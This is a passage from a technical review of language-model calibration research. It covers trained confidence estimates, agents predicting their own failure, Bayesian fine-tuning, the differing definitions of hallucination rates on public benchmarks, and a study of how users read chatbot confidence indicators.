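Consistency is 0 if the model is equally likely to choose any option and 1 if it always chooses the same one. If a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88, but its probability of answering correctly is only 0.01.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions than the medical ones were, and this similarity mattered more than the subject. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medical questions.

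The same pattern held for individual questions. Yax and colleagues measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the training data, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The farther a question was from the training data, the more the prediction matched consistency rather than accuracy. The models learned to track consistency early in training. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on familiar questions.

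Fine-tuning can teach a model that it is bad at a certain kind of question, but not which of its firm beliefs about other subjects are false. Like agreement between repeated answers, trained confidence therefore misses errors on unfamiliar subjects that the model would make every time. Trained confidence needs only one pass through the model, but on multiple-choice questions, anyone with the token probabilities can calculate consistency without training or repeated sampling.

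The results cover factual questions answered without reasoning. Reasoning first might expose some of a model's firm errors. The training also left these models unable to answer questions, so a system would need both the original and trained versions.

### Agents that learn which tasks they will fail

An agent can forecast its success well because it recognizes hard tasks or because it notices that the current attempt is going badly. An operator needs the second ability to decide whether to stop one run and start another. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) measures the two separately. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, stated at every step how likely it was to finish the task, and its reward depended on how closely each forecast matched the outcome of the run. AUROC across all runs reflects both abilities, so the paper also compares successful and failed attempts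 at the same task, where AUROC measures only the second.

On the household tasks of ALFWorld, four versions of the reward all improved the overall AUROC for the first three steps.

| Measure on ALFWorld | Before training | After training, four rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all runs, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| AUROC, all runs, first step only | 0.562 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
| AUROC, attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
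| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 |

The agent didn't clearly improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and no version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. Only a few tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so a small improvement could have gone undetected. The gain at the first step came before the agent received any feedback on its actions, which fits the explanation that it learned to recognize difficult tasks.

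The agent could also have achieved much of the fall in ECE just by learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. But its confidence did become more useful for ranking steps. Among the most confident tenth of early steps, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

TextWorld, a set of text-based games, was a partial exception. There, AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. At the first step, the attempts differ only in the action the agent has just chosen, so the agent may have learned to recognize a good opening move.

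### Learning from a Bayesian program's guesses

Fine-tuning can also target how a model responds to evidence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated user over five rounds. After each round, the model saw which flight the user preferred, so it could work out how much the user cared about price, duration, stops and departure time. A program that applied Bayes' rule to 624 possible sets of preferences was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely above chance.

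Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the model in two ways, using only the flight task. One version learned from the flights users preferred, and the other from the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. The table gives Gemma's accuracy after the last round.

| Task | Not fine-tuned | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
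| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The methods ranked in the same order for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on all three tasks. Training on the Bayesian guesses probably works better than training on the right answers because the guesses depend only on what the model has seen. In the first round, the right answer depends on preferences nobody has revealed yet, so a model trained on it learns from partly random targets.

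A model can recommend the right flight with the wrong confidence, which these scores don't measure. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* examined the probabilities behind the choices of the same fine-tuned Gemma models. The version trained on Bayesian guesses chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. Its uncertainty also matched the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 instead of 0.30. But both models put more probability on their chosen flight than the program did, so they still needed a correction for overconfidence.

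Qiu and colleagues also tried methods that don't retrain the model. Asking it to reason step by step brought no meaningful improvement. Having it rate the user's preferences and letting a program choose the flight generally did better than asking it to recommend a flight, both before and after fine-tuning. This method works only when a program can turn preferences into a choice, which is hard for real products in an online shop. The models they tested had no reasoning mode, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether newer reasoning models would benefit from the fine-tuning.

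### Trained and frozen methods on the same data

Two of these studies compare trained confidence with several methods that need less compute, using the same model and questions. The first six rows of the table come from Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, where every method except RLCR uses the model trained in the ordinary way. The last four come from Cacioli's trivia experiment, which uses MMLU as the unfamiliar test. The labels listed are those used for the confidence, and each score cell gives ECE, then AUROC, where available.

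| Method | Labelled questions | Access | Cost per answer | Familiar questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B:** RLCR | 20,000 | Weights for training, then text | 249 tokens | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.68 |
| Second model trained as a classifier | Yes | Text of the answers | A pass through a second 7B model | 0.07, 0.66 | 0.24, 0.58 |
| Linear probe | Yes | Activations | Almost nothing extra | 0.10, 0.55 | 0.38, 0.53 |
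| Probability of the answer | None | Token probabilities | Nothing extra | 0.36, 0.72 | 0.42, 0.60 |
| Stated confidence after an analysis | None | Text | 224 tokens | 0.34, – | 0.39, – |
| Stated confidence | None | Text | 92 tokens | 0.37, 0.50 | 0.46, 0.50 |
| **Gemma 3 4B:** fine-tuned stated confidence | 2,000 | Weights for training, then text | One answer | 0.18, 0.774 | –, 0.616 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 2,000 | Activations | Almost nothing extra | –, 0.805 | – |
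| Entropy of the first token | None | Token probabilities | Nothing extra | –, 0.701 | – |
| Stated confidence | None | Text | One answer | –, 0.554 | –, 0.535 |

On HotpotQA, the answer's probability ranked answers better than RLCR did, with no extra computation. Its ECE was poor because the probabilities were far too high, which isotonic regression fitted on some of the same labels could have corrected. Damani and colleagues' main comparison omits such a correction, so it doesn't show that training beats the best frozen method on familiar questions. The case for training is stronger on unfamiliar questions, where RLCR had an AUROC of 0.68 and the answer's probability had 0.60. A correction that preserves the order of the answers could not close that gap.

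In Cacioli's experiment, a simple probe on the frozen model ranked answers better than fine-tuning did, and a probe on a middle layer did better still, with an AUROC of 0.837. The comparison isn't exact because fine-tuning changed some of the answers. The probe also avoided the loss of accuracy that came with fine-tuning. Damani and colleagues' probe used only the final layer, which may partly explain its weak results.

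Hathidara also compares the trained agent's confidence with a regression that uses only the step number and the length of the reply. On recorded runs, the regression had AUROCs of 0.787 on ALFWorld, 0.855 on TextWorld and 0.799 on the simulated shop WebShop, while the trained agent's confidence had 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850. However, the step number provides no information at the start of a run, when the trained confidence is most useful.

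Other comparisons are missing or unfair. Damani and colleagues' main results don't compare RLCR with agreement between repeated answers, the strongest method without retraining in many question-answering tests. Researchers tested BaseCal, BASC and activation steering on different models and questions, so their scores can't be compared directly with RLCR's. A fair test would give each method the same model, labelled questions and computation per answer, and score them all on unfamiliar subjects.

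The reinforcement-learning experiments also used models with at most 30 billion parameters, so they don't show how much this training would help a leading commercial model, whose developer may already use something similar. Someone who uses such a model through an API usually can't run the training, but can still fit a correction to the confidence it states.

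## Public measurements of released models, and how readers use confidence

Most people who choose between released models can't run calibration experiments on them, so they rely on published scores. Hallucination rates are the most widely quoted, but benchmarks define them differently. Fewer public tests score stated confidence. When a chatbot displays its confidence, readers interpret the number differently.

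### How to count hallucinations

On short factual questions, a hallucination is a wrong answer given when the model could have said "I don't know". The hallucination rate depends on what the number of wrong answers is divided by. This table shows results for three invented models that answered the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong | 14 | 24 | 10 |
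| No answer | 6 | 36 | 85 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 70% | 40% | 11% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 15% | 38% | 67% |

Each rate puts the models in a different order. The first is the chance that a question produces a false answer. The second is how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one. Model A looks worst on this rate because it has so few questions left to get wrong. The third is the chance that an answer the model gives is wrong, which is what a reader usually wants to know. Model C does best on the first two rates, but two thirds of its answers are wrong.

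Real models show the same effect. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini's wrong answers make up 25% of the questions it didn't get right, but 57% of the answers it gave. For o4-mini, the two rates are 97% and 79%. GPT-5-mini has the lower hallucination rate on both measures, but a buyer who saw only the 25% would not guess that most of its answers were wrong.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark similar to SimpleQA, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt tells them that declining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.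 For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

With *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers, and *a* questions not attempted, the two main scores are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

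The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. The hallucination rate is the second of the three rates in the table of invented models.

The current version, 1.1, has only 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected others, and added new ones. Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared directly. When the benchmark first appeared in 2025, the best of 36 models had a net score of 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

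On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It did not answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, misreads the measure by saying that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time. Voss also reports that Carbon is among the models with an accuracy of at least 45%, so it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly. The same misreading makes other models look far worse than they are. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* points out that the model's 91% rate does not mean that 91% of its answers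 were false.

Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on the penalty for errors. Fable leads when a wrong answer loses one point. If it lost nine points, the penalty that matches a 90% confidence threshold, Fable would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while Carbon would score at least 45 − 9 × 2.3 = 24. Fable might decline more questions if the prompt stated that penalty, so these scores apply only to the models' behavior under the benchmark's own instructions.

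A low hallucination rate can also come from declining almost every question. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) observed a strong relationship between size and accuracy among open-weight models, so a model this small could probably answer few of the questions correctly. The company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives some credit for declining. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%, so a model that declined every question would earn a third of the points available from these two measures.

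The rate can also rise sharply when a model's behaviour changes only a little. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two Claude models on the original version of the benchmark. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43.4 |
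| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43.4 |

The newer model's hallucination rate was 9 points higher, but the model gave wrong answers to only 1.8% more of the questions. It also gave right answers to 1.8% more, so the net score didn't change. Most of the increase in the rate comes from dividing slightly more errors by a smaller number of questions.

### Unsupported claims in long answers

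A report or summary can contain dozens of claims, so marking the whole answer right or wrong gives little information. Some tests measure the share of claims that are unsupported, and others measure the share of answers that contain at least one unsupported claim. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose two models each write 100 summaries of 20 claims. The first makes 40 unsupported claims, all in the same 10 summaries, and the second makes 30, each in a different summary. The first model has the higher rate per claim (2% compared with 1.5%) but the lower rate per summary (10% compared with 30%).

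The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim also grows with length. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, 18% of ten-claim answers and 64% of fifty-claim answers contain at least one. A model can therefore improve its score by writing less. An unsupported claim can also be true, because a summary can add a correct fact that the source document doesn't contain.

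In legal work, one invented citation can make a whole document unusable. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, tests agents on 120 private legal tasks. Three judges check each result against a list of criteria and the source documents. If two of the three judges pass every criterion, the task scores 2/3, but any material hallucination reduces the score to 0. A law firm might treat such a document the same way, but the combined score doesn't show whether a model failed because it invented something or left something out.

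### Scoring stated confidence

AA-Omniscience doesn't collect models' stated confidence, so it can't measure calibration directly. Artificial Analysis also runs HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert questions, and prompts models to state their confidence, but the score it reports is accuracy.

*ConfidenceBench* scores the confidence itself. Its 200 questions come in four equal groups: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. The table shows some of the results. Lower Brier scores are better. The last column, calculated from the accuracy and the Brier score, shows how much lower each model's Brier score is than it would have been if the model had given its average accuracy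 as its confidence every time.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Gain over constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
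| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.120 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. The Brier scores alone hardly support this, because Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 tie to three decimal places. But Gemini owes more of its score to accuracy. Claude's confidence improved its Brier score about twice as much, and a version of ECE without bins was 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini. Which model is best calibrated is less clear, since GPT-5 with standard reasoning had a slightly lower ECE than Claude.

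Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. Flash-Lite, the worst, gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80%, and its accuracy hardly varied with its confidence.

The comparison with people is weak because it rests on one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The mix of questions also affects the ranking. Some models refused to quote from copyrighted books, and the benchmark scored those refusals as random guesses. GPT-5 Nano, for example, refused 18.7% of all questions. The models are also several releases behind those that lead AA-Omniscience, so the table isn't useful for choosing between current models.

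### Why scoreboards can't isolate a method

A scoreboard can show that a new release gives fewer wrong answers than the last one, but not why. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's higher overall score to fewer hallucinations. Google could have lowered the hallucination rate by changing the training, or by keeping the same weights and having the system decline to answer whenever two of its answers to a question disagreed.

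Sometimes a score comes from more than one model. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system flagged some requests for safety and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The current Fable 5.2 scores also come from a system with this kind of fallback.

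Comparing one model at different reasoning efforts is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the weights stay the same. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Fable 5.2's net score on AA-Omniscience rises from 64 to 65 to 67 over its three highest effort settings. But more reasoning also changes the answers, so these differences combine changes in accuracy and calibration. To measure a calibration method's effect, researchers have to run one frozen model on the same questions with and without the method, which public scoreboards don't do.

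Faulty benchmark questions can account for a larger share of a model's measured errors as the model improves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2% of MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If 3% of the answer key were wrong in a test like AA-Omniscience, this could account for a quarter of the errors of a model marked wrong on 12% of questions, but only a twentieth of the errors of a model marked wrong on 60%.

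Models may also have seen published questions in training. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average. That comparison dates from the launch in October 2026, when the public questions were new, so it will need repeating.

### What readers do with a confidence indicator

Even well-calibrated confidence is useful only if readers understand it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States.

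The people interviewed wanted chatbots to show their confidence, but disagreed about what it meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. These differences matter because someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" will miss errors that they might look for if they expected about one in seven answers to be wrong.

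In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Nearly 95% checked answers at least sometimes, usually by searching online or reading the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common checks.

In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one answer about caring for a houseplant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence indicator, with source icons, with both sources and confident or doubtful wording, or with nothing added. The researchers chose high or low confidence independently of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot from 1 to 5, then learned whether the answer was correct and rated the chatbot again.

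Among people who saw some form of confidence, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 on average, compared with 3.62 for those shown low confidence. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right, but it influenced ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects are small, and the small gap between right and wrong answers shows how little most people could tell from the answer itself. The format also mattered slightly, with percentages producing the lowest initial trust, although most of the people interviewed had preferred them.

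Once people knew whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Indicators could still be useful outside an experiment, where people often have to act before they find out whether an answer is right. But the experiment measured only opinions. It also showed each person a single answer, so nobody could learn whether the chatbot's confidence was reliable.

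Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell more after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, by an average of 0.57 points compared with 0.41. They suggest that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. But trust may have fallen further partly because high confidence had raised it to begin with. If a chatbot deliberately understates its confidence, displaying 60% for answers that are right 90% of the time, its users will also spend time checking answers that rarely need it and may reject some that are correct.
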